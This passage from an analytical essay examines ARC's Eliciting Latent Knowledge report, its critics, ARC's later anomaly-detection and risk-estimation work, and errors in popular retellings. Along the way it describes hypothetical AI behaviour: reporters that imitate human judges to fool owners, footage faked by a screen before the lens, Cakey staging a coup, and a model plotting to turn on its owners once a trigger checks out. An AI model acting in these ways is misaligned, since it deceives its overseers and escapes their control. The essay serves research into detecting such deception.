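Christiano and colleagues want to ask the reporter about the room, not about the AI's sincerity, and they don't expect anyone to believe it merely because it was trained to report. People could rely on it only if they had good reason to think that training had produced a direct translator and not a human simulator, and none of the report's strategies gives them that in every case. The critic is right that the reporter's answers are only as trustworthy as its training, but this is the problem Christiano and colleagues set out to solve. The objection is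 stronger when the predictor contains learned optimizers, which might work against the reporter, and that case is mostly postponed in the report.

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi had raised a more precise worry in February. In the report's design, one part of the system makes predictions and another chooses actions. If the planner were preparing a betrayal, the predictor might never have needed to infer this, so even an honest reporter attached to the predictor could not reveal it. A commenter often imagined a single large network with small heads for predicting, planning and reporting, so that the shared part would hold nearly all the relevant knowledge. Designers could also feed the planner's internal state to the reporter. Shimi concluded that the argument was basically a hardness result for ELK without access to the planner. In its simplest form, the SmartVault avoids the problem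 because its planner only searches over action sequences and has no hidden knowledge.

People also kept asking whether ELK was the whole alignment problem. Sam Marks, the biggest winner of the contest's first round, addressed this in April. If ELK worked extremely well, one could elicit from a predictor what humans really want, turn the answer into a utility function (a score for how good each outcome is), and train an agent to maximize it. Marks called this a pipe dream and thought that was why the report was limited to narrow questions. On this view, ELK was a stopgap to keep people safe until they solved alignment some other way.

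A commenter replied that even a perfect utility function might not be enough. Researchers had trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin, and it learned to run to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. Similarly, an AI might behave well under a perfect reward until it could seize power. Marks said he hadn't fully appreciated this and clarified that his post covered only the choice of a good objective.

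### Honest translations of the wrong words

In November 2022, a forum member posting as c.trout wrote the most philosophical critique, arguing that truth is mostly a distraction in ELK and that the real difficulty is interpretation. It is one of the more careful pieces written about the report, but nobody commented on it.

The argument starts from an assumption that favors ARC, that training always produces an honest translator. This is a reporter that reads the predictor's state through a dictionary without changing what it finds. The dictionary links words such as "diamond" to parts of the predictor. But training only checks whether the teacher's answers are true under that dictionary. Logicians call a reading that makes a set of sentences true a *model* of those sentences, and one set of sentences can have many models.

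The 1,000 training clips from the start of this report show how that goes wrong. Suppose the predictor has one variable for whether the diamond is on the pedestal and another for whether the footage shows something that looks like a diamond. In 990 clips, both variables agree with the teacher. In the other ten, a thief has left a replica and fooled the teacher. A dictionary that links "the diamond is there" to the first variable makes 990 of the teacher's answers true, but one that links it to the second makes all 1,000 true, so training favors the second. The resulting reporter isn't lying, because it accurately reports the variable it reads, but it uses "the diamond is there" to mean that the footage shows something that looks like a diamond.

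In c.trout's example, the dictionary links "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs. More data, or a penalty on complexity, would weed out many dictionaries that fit only by coincidence. A reporter that the post calls a Gödelizer would be harder to get rid of. It works out what the teacher would say, then searches for a reading of the predictor that makes that answer true. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, whose completeness theorem guarantees that every consistent set of first-order sentences has a model.

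Such a reading is easy to find if the reporter may choose a new one for every clip. Suppose it can pick from 20 unrelated yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to be yes or no. The chance that none matches the teacher's answer is one in 2^20, or about one in a million. As c.trout admits, this looks a lot like a human simulator that does pointless extra work. But the reporter may be able to learn how to build these readings without learning to simulate the teacher.

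Restricting the reporter to narrow questions doesn't remove the difficulty. "Is the diamond in the room?" is as plain as any question in the report, but it is still hard to decide which part of the predictor "diamond" refers to. But the restriction does settle which reading is right. A replica diamond meets the report's conditions for a counterexample, so a reporter that reads the appearance variable is wrong.

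An honest translator in c.trout's sense is thus weaker than the report's direct translator, which has the right dictionary by definition. Finding that dictionary is ontology identification, which the report already treats as the central difficulty. The post's new contribution is a bad reporter that uses the predictor's state, so a regularizer that penalizes only reporters that ignore this state would not catch it.

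The post then argues that the report drifts from translation toward a reporter that knows the true state of the vault, which would amount to automating science. This seems to misdescribe ARC's goal. If the predictor is mistaken about the diamond, a reporter that passes on the mistake has not failed by ARC's standard, which concerns only what the predictor knows. The criticism applies better to some of the report's strategies, especially those that try to teach the labelers more science.

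c.trout's remedy is to train the reporter, throughout the predictor's training, on interpretability experts' accounts of what pieces of the network represent. "Neptune" refers to the planet partly because people gave it that name in 1846 and have passed the name on ever since. Similarly, researchers who watch a concept first form in a network have a better chance of knowing later what it represents.

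The post also gives a harder case for narrow questions. In 1763, nobody knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose the vault contains jadeite and a plan turns it into nephrite, when only jadeite matters for human flourishing, though nobody knows this yet. The owner asks whether the jade is still there, and the plain answer is yes. c.trout proposes that the reporter check its answer under every way people might later refine their vocabulary, and warn the owner if the answer changes. If 50 of 100 refinements restrict "jade" to jadeite and 50 to nephrite, the answer is no in half of them, so the owner gets a warning. The answer to "Did a thief come in?" is the same in all 100, so it triggers no warning.

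The warnings might become constant as the predictor came to know more than human science. c.trout acknowledges that an owner who rejected every plan that came with a warning could then end up with a vault no better than one run by human experts. Christiano and colleagues accept that narrow answers will miss some things, and they propose no comparable warning for the owner.

Tom McGrath, an interpretability researcher who had studied how DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero represents human concepts, agreed that ELK belongs close to interpretability. He thought the core of the problem becomes fairly clear to anyone who starts thinking about interpretability, and said he had run into many of the same concerns in his AlphaZero work. He didn't find much of the later work on solving ELK useful, and said it "often reinvented existing methods".

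### Is one counterexample enough?

Soares complained about a danger that ARC's test cases leave out. Several other readers thought the test was already too hard to pass.

In one forum exchange, a reader proposed forcing the predictor to use concepts compatible with human ones. The reply was that the most accurate predictor might be one that nobody can understand, so developers who accepted the restriction could lose out to developers who didn't. The idea might work in practice if the restriction hurt performance only slightly and people coordinated, but ARC wasn't looking for that kind of solution. A reader then wondered why this objection wasn't a very general counterexample. Someone else asked to see a strategy that ARC believed would solve ELK but had rejected only because it was too inefficient, to get a sense of what can survive the breaker. The report's plan to have AI assistants educate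 the labelers is close to such a strategy, since the breaker defeats it by pointing to the computation it would require.

An anonymous forum member went further in March 2022 and argued that the problem as stated has no solution. The argument reduces ELK to two yes-or-no facts. People can see whether the room looks fine, but not whether someone has tampered with it. They want an AI that says yes only if the room looks fine and there has been no tampering. They can train it to say no more often when the room looks fine, but they can't aim the extra noes at the cases with tampering, because they don't know which those are. An AI that copies human judgment could also fit the training data, and so could one that is right almost all the time but fools its owner in about one case in a hundred.

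One commenter objected at length before the two sides discovered that they agreed. The commenter had assumed that nobody could solve the problem without relaxing it somehow, and thought the whole point of the contest was to find an interesting way to relax it.

The argument is sound for training on human labels alone, and ARC also doubted that better labels would be enough. But the reporter can also read the predictor's internal state, which in ELK contains the secret. ARC tried to make training use that information by adding regularizers. ARC also does not require a strategy to work in every logically possible case, because the breaker has to describe a plausible one.

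Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy that fails in even one simple case, partly because they fear that a method may stop working without warning. Another reason is that, with a Bayes net, they can say exactly what an honest reporter would do, and they see no reason why such a predictor would force a reporter to lie. They would find it weird if a strategy worked on real, messy networks but failed on a Bayes net. If they found a strategy that handled every simple case, they would move on to messier ones and eventually to experiments.

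This is a good argument for studying simple cases first. It is a weaker reason to reject a strategy for practical use, and Christiano didn't use it that way. He expected ARC's research to help with ELK in practice even if the worst-case problem proved impossible, mainly by suggesting algorithms and difficulties to consider. Cotra understood MIRI to be quite skeptical that a worst-case solution exists. MIRI was therefore encouraging ways of building AI that would make the AI's thinking more like a person's, which would make ELK easier.

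### From a reporter to an alarm

ARC also restated the problem for the contest, reducing it to getting models to honestly answer "straightforward" questions whose right answer is unambiguous and known to the model. This version omits the camera but keeps both limits on the questions.

Their forecasts were harder to meet. In the report, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress, either toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem is hard. They saw little reason to think they were stuck. Xu's April estimate of about one in three is lower than Christiano's 50% in the report, but Christiano was estimating the chance that a worst-case solution exists, and Xu the chance that ARC would find one, so the difference doesn't show that ARC had lost confidence.

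In the discussion of Soares's July post, Christiano said that ARC was trying to write down algorithms that solve ELK using *heuristic arguments*. A heuristic argument supports a best guess where no proof is available, often by assuming that two things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. ARC still looked for cases where the algorithms did the wrong thing, so it had kept the builder and breaker method, though its strategies had changed.

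In November 2022, Christiano presented the new approach as *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which doesn't require translating the predictor's knowledge for the owner. The system looks for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond in ordinary cases. That explanation is roughly that there is a diamond in front of a working camera. When a new plan also leads to footage of a diamond, the system checks whether the same explanation accounts for it. If the footage comes from a screen in front of the lens, the usual explanation doesn't apply, and the system alerts the owner.

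This avoids the dictionary problem, at least on the surface, because nobody has to tell the system which of its variables means "diamond". But the owner learns less, because an alarm indicates only that the picture has an unusual cause, which might be harmless, and doesn't answer questions. The method also depends heavily on what counts as the same explanation.

ARC listed these difficulties a few weeks later. According to ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, published in December 2022, its plan for solving ELK involved three major challenges:

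1. Turning "explanation" into something precise, using heuristic arguments.
2. Finding sufficiently specific explanations for a model's important behaviors.
3. Checking whether a particular instance of a behavior happens *because of* a given explanation.

Christiano had some intuition for why the first and third should be possible and expected significant progress on them within six months. He had no simple argument that anyone could find the explanations, and considered finding them the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

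The hope for the end of 2022 therefore came partly true. ARC had no solution, but it could say more exactly where it expected to get stuck, which also counted as progress under the report's forecast.

### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

ARC's later research moved toward estimating how likely a model is to do something catastrophic, even when the chance is far too small for ordinary testing to reveal. Rohin Shah pointed out how such an estimate could go badly wrong. For example, a model might plan to turn on its owners once somebody factors a famously difficult number, and run five checks to make sure the news isn't fake. If each check has a 1% chance of passing and the checks are treated as independent, the estimated chance of all five passing is one in ten billion. But all five would pass if somebody actually factored the number, so the true chance could be close to 1%.

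Shah didn't think this proved the task impossible. Mark Xu of ARC wrote in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies* that it was "overall not that likely that everything pans out as hoped". He mentioned other routes, such as learning some of what the estimator needs from experiments, and still hoped that ARC's agenda might one day solve the entire problem.

In spring 2025, David Matolcsi published three critical posts on obstacles in ARC's agenda, one each on finding explanations, anomaly detection and estimating small probabilities. One difficulty was deciding where explanation should stop. A model relies partly on facts about the world that nobody could derive from its weights, so ARC could excuse any failure by attributing the unexplained behavior to such facts. Commenters replied that ARC doesn't plan to draw a sharp line between what needs explaining and what doesn't, and that it can now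 test its methods on purely computational systems, where this excuse isn't available. For example, ARC should be able to work out from a chess program itself how much less often the program wins after losing its queen, and more accurately than by playing a batch of games.

The most recent account of the agenda is an overview that ARC published in 2026, by a researcher who speaks only for himself. In the hoped-for plan, ARC would watch a model's training, record each piece of structure as it appears, and use these records to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. It would then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The plan depends on estimators that never assume unseen behavior resembles observed behavior.

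One of the overview's examples illustrates that rule. Each number below 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers at random and finds 520 with an even count and 480 with an odd count, so their scores total 40. Ordinary sampling divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates an average of 0.04. The other kind of estimator starts from the presumption that the scores cancel out and changes its estimate only for the numbers it has checked, so it divides 40 by 2^30 and gets about 0.00000004. It does not extend the slight excess to the unchecked numbers. In the ELK report, people assumed the opposite when they expected a reporter that was honest on the easy clips to be honest on the hard ones.

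The researcher argues that no practical analysis may be able to show how a model's finished weights work, which is why ARC wants to watch them form. In 2022, c.trout had already suggested following each of a network's concepts from its first appearance, though for different reasons.

Anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner". The researcher says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't begin to explain how it would work, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Anomaly detection was the third challenge on the December 2022 list, and one of the two on which Christiano had expected significant progress within six months. ARC also lacks a clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for the kind of estimator it wants. It has done better on estimation itself, with an algorithm that beats sampling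 for one simple type of neural network, averaged over random weights.

The main text of the overview doesn't mention ELK. The nearest equivalent is in its discussion of what to align a model to, which the researcher considers the most neglected part of the agenda. ARC would need a rule for scoring a model's actions, and he wants it to reward actions that make the world good, but not actions that only make the user *think* it is good. He calls telling these apart a real technical problem and says ARC has spent very little time on it recently.

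## What the retellings changed

ARC's 2026 overview doesn't mention ELK or a vault when it explains how a good outcome differs from one that only looks good. Most 2022 retellings of the report kept the name and the vault but changed how the AI works, what its owner wants to ask, or why ARC rejected some way of training it.

ARC can edit its report at any time, so a mismatch between the report and a retelling could come from a later revision. That seems unlikely for most of the differences below, because Alexander and Karnofsky copied long passages into their 2022 posts, and those passages match the current text almost word for word.

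### The AI that runs the vault

Christiano and colleagues build the SmartVault's AI from a predictor, a model of people's verdicts, and a search over actions that "executes whichever are predicted to have the best consequences". The predictor is trained only to forecast footage. No part of the system is better or worse off if the diamond is stolen.

In Alexander's version for Astral Codex Ten, people reward or punish a single AI according to whether they see a diamond, and he concludes that the AI "was always a reward-getting machine".

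This is easier to follow, but it loses the best reason for thinking there is any hidden knowledge to elicit. The report's predictor could hardly predict the footage from a covered lens without taking the covering into account. A guard that learns from rewards doesn't have to predict anything. It might only have learned to stand aside when a thief brings a photograph, because doing so was rewarded. A truth-telling head attached to such a guard might have no hidden knowledge to report.

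Alexander also moves the report's uncertainty from the reporter to the guard. He writes that the guard could learn that "good" means the diamond is safe, or that it means people think so, and that the AI will settle this "for inscrutable AI reasons" or by flipping a coin. The report's search gives two plans with the same predicted footage the same score, so it would protect the diamond only if real protection happened to produce the best-looking footage. A lucky training run therefore can't help in the way Alexander's readers might hope.

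His change had some basis in the report. Christiano and colleagues describe the vault's AI under the heading "model-based RL", meaning reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) in which the AI plans with a learned model. In a footnote they add that the problem carries over "almost verbatim to model-free RL agents", which learn from rewards without such a model, as long as the agent has learned something that helps it do well in training.

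The ELK report even has a character much like Alexander's guard. To explain how ELK might fit into a larger plan, it uses what it calls a silly example about Cakey, an AI that learns by baking cakes and getting a score from 1 to 10 for each. Once Cakey is clever enough, it stages a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces everyone to rate its cakes as 10s forever.

The original vault story also sometimes makes the AI sound like an opponent. On the page about extra sensors, Christiano and colleagues worry about having to "protect the diamond from the SmartVault AI itself" and about AI systems "searching for plans to fool us". An AI searching for plans that produce good footage may well find some that fool people, but it isn't literally searching for plans to fool them. Hobbhahn goes only one step further in summarizing the same page, writing that "the AI wants to create the appearance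 of the gem being still there".

Karnofsky made a smaller change and acknowledged it. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, he writes of "rewarding" an AI through trial and error, by which he means rewarding it for telling the truth about the diamond, not for guarding it. He explains in a footnote that he uses the word colloquially and would have written "loss function" if he had thought lay readers would understand it. His appendix accurately describes the predictor and the search in the report's own words.

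AISafety.info's *How is the Alignment Research Center trying to solve Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives no such warning when it calls the predictor "an AI agent" that forecasts the world and then acts. A later research paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), also describes ELK as the problem of training "an AI agent", but it keeps the essential feature that some facts about the environment are hidden from the person asking.

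The fable about King Croesus is closer to the original design than any of these, because one of the dog's heads forecasts outcomes and another judges them. The author also points out that the story has no malicious actor, since the dog only cares about cookies.

### Truth serum

Christiano and colleagues want answers only to questions "that are already meaningful to the human" and that have one clear answer for anyone who understood what had happened. An appendix gives a more specific account of what the answers are for. Suppose that the footage shows happy people. The ordinary story behind it is that the people are well and a working camera is filming them. There are other stories that would produce the same footage:

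- The data don't come from the camera at all.
- The camera is pointing at a moving picture of people.
- The figures are machines, or actors trained to look happy.
- Tiny computers control some of the people's neurons.

The reporter has to reveal when the ordinary story is false, but it doesn't have to identify the true one. If the real explanation involves technology that the owner has never heard of, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" would accept "it just happened by chance" for the rest of the explanation.

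In the 2021 report, the reporter only has to answer questions, and "no" is a good enough answer. Hobbhahn hopes that the model will reveal its true beliefs "pro-actively", as if it had drunk a truth serum. His sample answer begins "Oh btw" and explains that somebody has stolen the gem, which still seems to be there because one sensor has been twisted and another is frozen. A reader would conclude that a solution to ELK volunteers warnings and explains how the theft was hidden.

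The answer a model would give on truth serum can even contradict the one Christiano and colleagues want. In one of the report's examples, people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while their AI knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether there was miasma in the room. A model on truth serum would presumably say that miasma doesn't exist. Christiano and colleagues would want it to say yes, because something real lies behind the pattern of illness that these people attribute to miasma. If a terrorist had poisoned all ten guests, they would want it to say no. They don't think the example is clear enough to decide whether a strategy works, but it shows how much their idea of a good answer differs from a full and frank account.

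Hobbhahn's example of an assistant that finds the best education policy also goes beyond the limit, since which policy is best is not a plain fact about the world. But he keeps part of the limit when he explains that an answer counts as a failure only if it is unambiguously wrong about something concrete that a person can understand. A careful reader could work out from this that the truth serum was an exaggeration.

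Alexander widens the problem by starting with GPT-3 and broken mirrors. Anyone can check whether a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, but ELK is hard because nobody can check the answers that matter most. Alexander reaches this difficulty when he supposes that the AI is smarter than its questioner, and someone who stopped reading before then might think ELK was about chatbots that repeat superstitions. Christiano and colleagues do connect ELK to "truthful AI", a proposed set of norms against AI systems misrepresenting reality, and describe their counterexamples as very simple obstructions to it. The question Alexander wants to ask a truthful AI, whether an action will lead to murder, is straightforward enough to fall within the report's scope.

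### Asking about the camera or about lying

The forum critic who coined "ELK shaving" restated a paragraph on page 7 of the report as a plan to ask "whether AI is saying the truth" and to treat a "no" as proof of lying. The critic showed the paragraph as an image, and it is almost certainly the one in which Christiano and colleagues imagine asking "whether the video shows what's actually happening in the room".

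The predictor in the report hasn't lied. It correctly forecast that the camera would show a diamond, so if someone asked whether its forecast was true, the right answer would be yes. The plan is to ask whether the diamond is actually in the room, which the forecast left out. Retelling this as asking an AI whether it is lying makes the plan look foolish, because asking a suspected liar that question wouldn't tell anyone much.

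The paragraph just above the one the critic translated would have prevented the mistake. There, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that the facts in question are "objective properties of the outside world" and have nothing to do with the AI's aims or honesty. The report's subtitle, "How to tell if your eyes deceive you", also attributes the deception to the eyes.

AISafety.info's writers make a related change when they suggest using the reporter to find "deceptive/misaligned thoughts in the predictor" and then training them away. According to the page-7 passage, evaluators wouldn't need to understand anything else about the AI's mental state. Christiano and colleagues do link ELK to deception, but they expect the *techniques* that solve ELK to help with an AI that behaves well only during training, because both problems call for a regularizer that favors an honest model over a dishonest one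 with the same loss. They don't propose asking the reporter whether the AI is deceptive.

The report's vocabulary is partly to blame. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls the good reporter "honest" and finds no reason why any reporter would be "forced to lie". Readers who see reporters described this way can easily come to think that the whole exercise is an interrogation.

### Which reporter training would find

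With perfect labels, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss, and Christiano and colleagues write that it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find". Karnofsky says the report discusses the possibility that "the most simple, natural way for the AI to learn this task" is to answer as a human judge would.

The report leaves open whether training would produce the good reporter or the bad one by default. When it introduces the baseline strategy, it says that "the most natural way to answer questions may be to directly translate" the predictor's understanding into human language. A reader of Karnofsky's summary would probably think instead that the bad reporter is the expected result and that the good one needs a special trick.

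Karnofsky described this only as a possibility, though. He said it wasn't clear how much the issue would matter in practice and admitted that his description was oversimplified. A footnote gives the missing step, which is that an AI's basic concepts might differ so much from ours that predicting people's answers becomes easier than translating between its concepts and ours. He had moved the conclusion of a later argument into his account of the basic problem.

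The AISafety.info entry gets the basic problem wrong. It attributes the problem to people's labeling mistakes, which Christiano and colleagues deliberately set aside because the tie remains "even if the human never makes a mistake". Someone who had read only that entry could reasonably suggest hiring better labelers as a solution.

Alexander keeps the tie and quotes the sentence about it in full, but he overstates what happens when the labels contain errors. He says that if people mark examples of successful trickery as good, the AI "will definitely learn" to convince humans that the diamond is safe. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that training "would prefer" the human simulator if the human ever makes a mistake, which sounds nearly as strong. However, a footnote and an appendix add that a method with a built-in preference for the honest reporter would tolerate some errors.

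The fable's jar of colored balls handles this best, because the author leaves open which kind of reporter Croesus will draw.

### Three penalties and how each one fails

The clearest errors in the retellings are about particular strategies, and it helps to have the originals in view. A regularizer adds a term to the loss:

total loss = answering loss + λ × penalty

Here λ is the weight on the penalty. If the labels are perfect, both reporters have an answering loss of zero, so the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss.

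One option is to penalize complexity, for instance by keeping the reporter's weights small or stopping training early. A translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, not the whole human model of the world. Designers could even train a reporter for a single question, so that the translator needs very few definitions.

The breaker replies that the definitions can be enormous. The report gives a precise example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules about their neighbors. The predictor knows the rules and tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects with familiar behavior, such as one that always adds 5 to the count and moves diagonally. To translate, a reporter must store the exact pattern of cells behind each object.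 That is easy for a five-cell object, but a million-cell object requires a million-cell pattern. A description of how the objects behave grows much more slowly, so past some size, simulating the human is simpler than translating.

Another option is to penalize computation time, in the hope that looking up what the predictor has already worked out is quicker than simulating a person. The same reply has some force here, because if the predictor's Bayes net has 10^13 nodes, even a lookup may mean consulting a huge number of them. But the computation used by the report's simulator isn't fixed either. It does the best inference it can, and some inference problems are so hard that it could use almost any amount of computation on them. The predictor has already done its own inference, so the translator may have an advantage that lasts as predictors grow.

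The breaker therefore has to argue that the inference problems *in the training data* might be fairly easy. Christiano and colleagues use encrypted messages to show that perfect inference can't always be done with little computation, which is a problem for the simulator. But the simulator may never have to solve such a problem to match the labels, and the translator couldn't read a message that nobody can decrypt either. The researchers say that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones, and they can't rule out a clever dataset that makes translation take less computation than simulation.

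The last of the three penalizes reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator might tell whether there is a diamond by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, which would give meaningless answers with a different predictor. The simulator needs only the nodes that hold the video, so it works with any predictor that stores video in the same way.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges that this can look like a hack and justifies it in a footnote. A translator contains a lot of information about its predictor, so its parameters could also help specify the predictor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor takes 10,000 parameters to describe, the simulator 1,000 and the translator 5,000. The predictor and the simulator together take 11,000. If knowing the translator saves 4,500 of the predictor's parameters, the predictor and the translator together take only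 10,500, so the translator is favored.

The breaker answers with the simulator that memorizes its predictor, which gets the best possible score on this penalty. One random spot check before each question is enough, so the simulator needs hardly any extra computation. The translator still wins, because the simulator has to store the predictor, which brings its total to 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000 parameters.

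So the breaker must also assume that the predictor is simple to describe. A model of physics might have a vast number of nodes that all obey the same few laws. If describing it takes only 300 parameters, the memorizing simulator needs 1,300, while the translator still needs its 5,000. But a predictor must also know which arrangements of atoms are likely, including everything it knows about people, and that can't be simple. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" expresses doubt that this rescues the penalty but says that the question "isn't completely settled".

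### What happened to the penalties

In Hobbhahn's account of the time penalty, the translator is the one that has to deal with encryption. He writes that the reporter might face "exponentially hard problems on top of the SmartVault predictor", such as deciphering a message, and that simulating the human then takes less computation. (He also states the strategy's assumption backwards, as if it needed the honest reporter's extra work to be the larger of the two.)

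An invented example shows why it matters whether the simulator or the translator has to solve the hard problems. The simulator uses 1,000 units of computation on an ordinary question, whatever the size of the predictor. The translator uses 10 units plus one for every 10^10 nodes in the predictor, which comes to 110 units with 10^12 nodes and 1,010 with 10^13. If one clip in ten is hard, and working out the answer for a hard clip takes an extra million units, the extra computation averages 100,000 units per clip.

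| Training clips | Simulator | Translator, 10^12 nodes | Translator, 10^13 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips only | 1,000 | 110 | 1,010 |
| One in ten is hard for human-style inference, but the predictor has already solved it | 101,000 | 110 | 1,010 |
| One in ten contains a message that neither reporter can decrypt | 1,000 | 110 | 1,010 |
| Hobbhahn's version: the translator must decrypt the message | 1,000 | 100,110 | 101,010 |

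With ordinary clips, the penalty works for the smaller predictor and narrowly fails for the larger one. Adding clips that are hard for the simulator makes it work again, up to predictors of about 10^15 nodes. Undecryptable messages make no difference, assuming both reporters give up quickly. In Hobbhahn's version, the same kind of clip makes the strategy fail even for the smaller predictor.

The two accounts give a designer opposite advice. Christiano and colleagues say that the builder should look for inference problems that are hard enough and put them in the training data. A reader of the summary would try to keep such problems out, and would also think that ARC had a firm reply to the time penalty, when ARC had left the idea open for further research. Christiano and colleagues also did not need honesty to be the fastest policy overall. They would be happy if the fastest reporter used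 translation as one of its internal tools, because they had some hope of extracting the translation afterwards.

The Croesus fable simplifies the time penalty differently. Lydia replies that a dog who thinks in smells would answer faster from a small model of the king. Her reply works only if the simulator's computation time is fixed, and the fable ends before anyone questions this assumption. The fable does present the scene as a first glimpse and refers readers to the report.

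Hobbhahn's version of the complexity penalty compares the wrong things. He says the penalty relies on the human model being more complex than the vault AI's prediction model. In the Game of Life example, the prediction model is little more than a few rules applied to many cells, so it could easily be simpler than the human model. The penalty still fails, because the translation between the two models is long.

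He also tells readers that regularization "is not intended as a solution to ontology identification", since it doesn't ensure that the AI's ontology resembles ours. Christiano and colleagues say the opposite just before they introduce the regularizers, writing that the rest of the report, apart from one appendix, "is focused on ontology identification in particular". The Alignment Research Center likewise describes the core difficulty in its announcement as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

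Hobbhahn is right that no regularizer in the report makes the AI think like a person, but ontology identification doesn't require that. It only requires linking words like "diamond" and "robber" to the right parts of the AI's model, which a direct translator already does. A reader who relied on Hobbhahn's note would wrongly think that even a perfect regularizer would leave the main problem unsolved.

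Alexander gives a good explanation of the penalty on working with many predictors, using the example of a Chinese translator who ought to be baffled by Klingon. He then says that the memorizing reporter "would do better under a complexity penalty" because it works only with the exact pattern it was given. That is why it does well on the many-predictors penalty. It does worse under a complexity penalty, because it has to store a copy of the predictor. The mix-up is understandable, since the two penalties were meant to be used together. But in his version neither penalty counts against the memorizing reporter, so the breaker no longer needs the extra assumption about simple predictors. Hobbhahn also stops at the memorizing reporter, although he warns that he is skipping details.

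As a result, readers of either account would think the idea was hopeless. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says it has "significant promise" in the apparently typical case where the reporter is much simpler than the predictor. The report also includes it in what its authors would try if they were handed a powerful AI without warning.

Alexander's choice of examples also makes his account gloomier. He calls his three strategies a representative sample, but he leaves out the time penalty and the penalty for inconsistent answers across similar scenes, where the authors thought the breaker's case was weakest. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls its argument against the inconsistency penalty "very far from watertight". Alexander does say that the authors remained optimistic, but a reader who knew only his three examples would have trouble seeing why.

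### Harmless, misleading, or there from the start

A change is harmless if the reader could still judge a proposed strategy much as ARC would. By that standard, Karnofsky's loose use of "reward" is harmless, and so is the Klingon test, even though the actual penalty is applied during training and is not a trap for a finished reporter. Other changes would lead a reader to propose the wrong strategy or give up on the right one.

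| Change | Where | What a reader would wrongly infer | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reward" stands in for a loss function | Karnofsky | Very little, and a footnote explains it | Harmless |
| Imitating the judge becomes the natural result | Karnofsky | Training is expected to produce the bad reporter | Mostly harmless, because he hedges |
| A predictor and a search become one agent | Astral Codex Ten, AISafety.info | The AI has a motive to deceive its owner | Partly in the report |
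| A question about the camera becomes one about lying | The "ELK shaving" post | The plan relies on a liar's confession | Misleading, with some help from the report's wording |
| Plain questions become a truth serum | Hobbhahn | The AI will volunteer and explain whatever matters | Misleading |
| Only labeling mistakes favor the simulator | AISafety.info | Better labels would solve ELK | Misleading |
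| Encryption burdens the translator | Hobbhahn | Hard training clips help the bad reporter | Misleading |
| Regularizers have nothing to do with ontology identification | Hobbhahn | The main problem would survive a perfect regularizer | Misleading |
| The many-predictors penalty merges with the complexity penalty | Astral Codex Ten | The memorizing reporter has no weakness | Misleading |

The errors about strategies probably harmed the general public least and people who wanted to work on the problem most. Someone who only wants to know what ELK is doesn't need to know about encryption, but someone looking for a new regularizer might drop one of the better leads in the report because of them.

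The truth serum comparison is harder to blame on any one writer. Christiano and colleagues call the vault a simplified caricature, and it happens to hide a limit they cared about, on the kinds of questions to be answered. Whether the diamond is on the pedestal, whether the camera works and whether a thief came in are all plain questions that fall within the limit, so people can retell the entire story without noticing it.

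Retellings could have shown this with a different toy example, from an appendix to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in which an AI builds a strawberry from scratch and puts it on a plate. According to the report, a solution to ELK shouldn't be expected to settle whether the object is really a strawberry, because nobody has decided which arrangements of atoms count, but it should reveal that the object never grew on a strawberry plant.

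## Who read the report and who read a retelling

The errors in the retellings matter most if people who wanted to work on ELK relied on a retelling instead of the report. ARC never published the report as a paper, so the original was itself an informal document. The common claim that researchers learned the problem mainly through informal channels is therefore, taken literally, true almost by definition. It is harder to tell how many people opened the report and how many knew the problem only from a talk, a blog post or a friend.

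### Two reviews from January 2023

In January 2023, two LessWrong members reviewed the announcement of the report as part of the site's yearly look back at older posts. One, who posts as Akash and had entered the prize contest, guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly 500 or more. Akash also described retreats and daily talk about it in Berkeley, California, where many alignment researchers work.

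Akash also listed things that people misunderstood. Some were unsure whether ELK was all of alignment, although developers with an honest reporter would still have to decide what the AI should aim for and make it pursue that aim. Some didn't understand where the predictor comes from. ARC assumes that developers can train one on footage in the ordinary way, and asks how to add a reporter to it. Others thought the reporter had to be superintelligent. The report treats it as a translator that is typically much simpler than the predictor, although Soares argued that a reporter able to keep up with a fast-improving AI would have to be very capable.

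None of this matches the worst mistakes in the written retellings, such as the idea that better labels would solve ELK. Conversation seems to have produced its own confusions and leaves no text to compare with the report.

Akash's lower figure is easy to believe because the contest alone could account for it. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. In the first round, 25 people sent 30 distinct proposals, or 1.2 each. At that rate, about 164 people entered. If entrants averaged closer to two each because some tried again in the second round, the number falls to about 100. With 164 entrants, reaching 500 would take roughly two more people for each one, which is plausible for a group that talked about the problem every day, but nobody counted these people. Akash also didn't define "engaged", and a contest entrant in Berkeley would have met far more people interested in ELK than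 an alignment researcher elsewhere.

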